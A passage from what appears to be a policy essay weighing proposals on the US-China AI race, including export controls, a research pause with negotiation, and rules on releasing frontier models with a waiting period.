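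That is a serious drawback, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to slow China down and has room to take reasonable precautions. Amodei wants Congress to pass three bills, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, alongside tighter export controls. A lead is also worth less if China can steal the technology behind it, and time spent on security makes theft harder.

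Lifland doubts that a domestic slowdown can last long enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any American lead, so the United States needs an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, Lifland would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei also wants coordination with China and welcomed the White House's steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but has much more confidence in what American companies and laws can achieve first.

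This objection applies more strongly to mandatory release than to a waiting period. Under Patel's rule, a Chinese company could start using a new American model in its research on the day of release, while the American company that built it would have to wait another 90 days. Patel proposes that released models refuse such work. But a refusal is another filter, and a determined foreign laboratory has more time, money and expertise to get around it than most of the people filters are meant to stop. Brinton's rule has less of this problem because the developer could start on the same day as its rivals. Brinton expects the United States would keep its lead.
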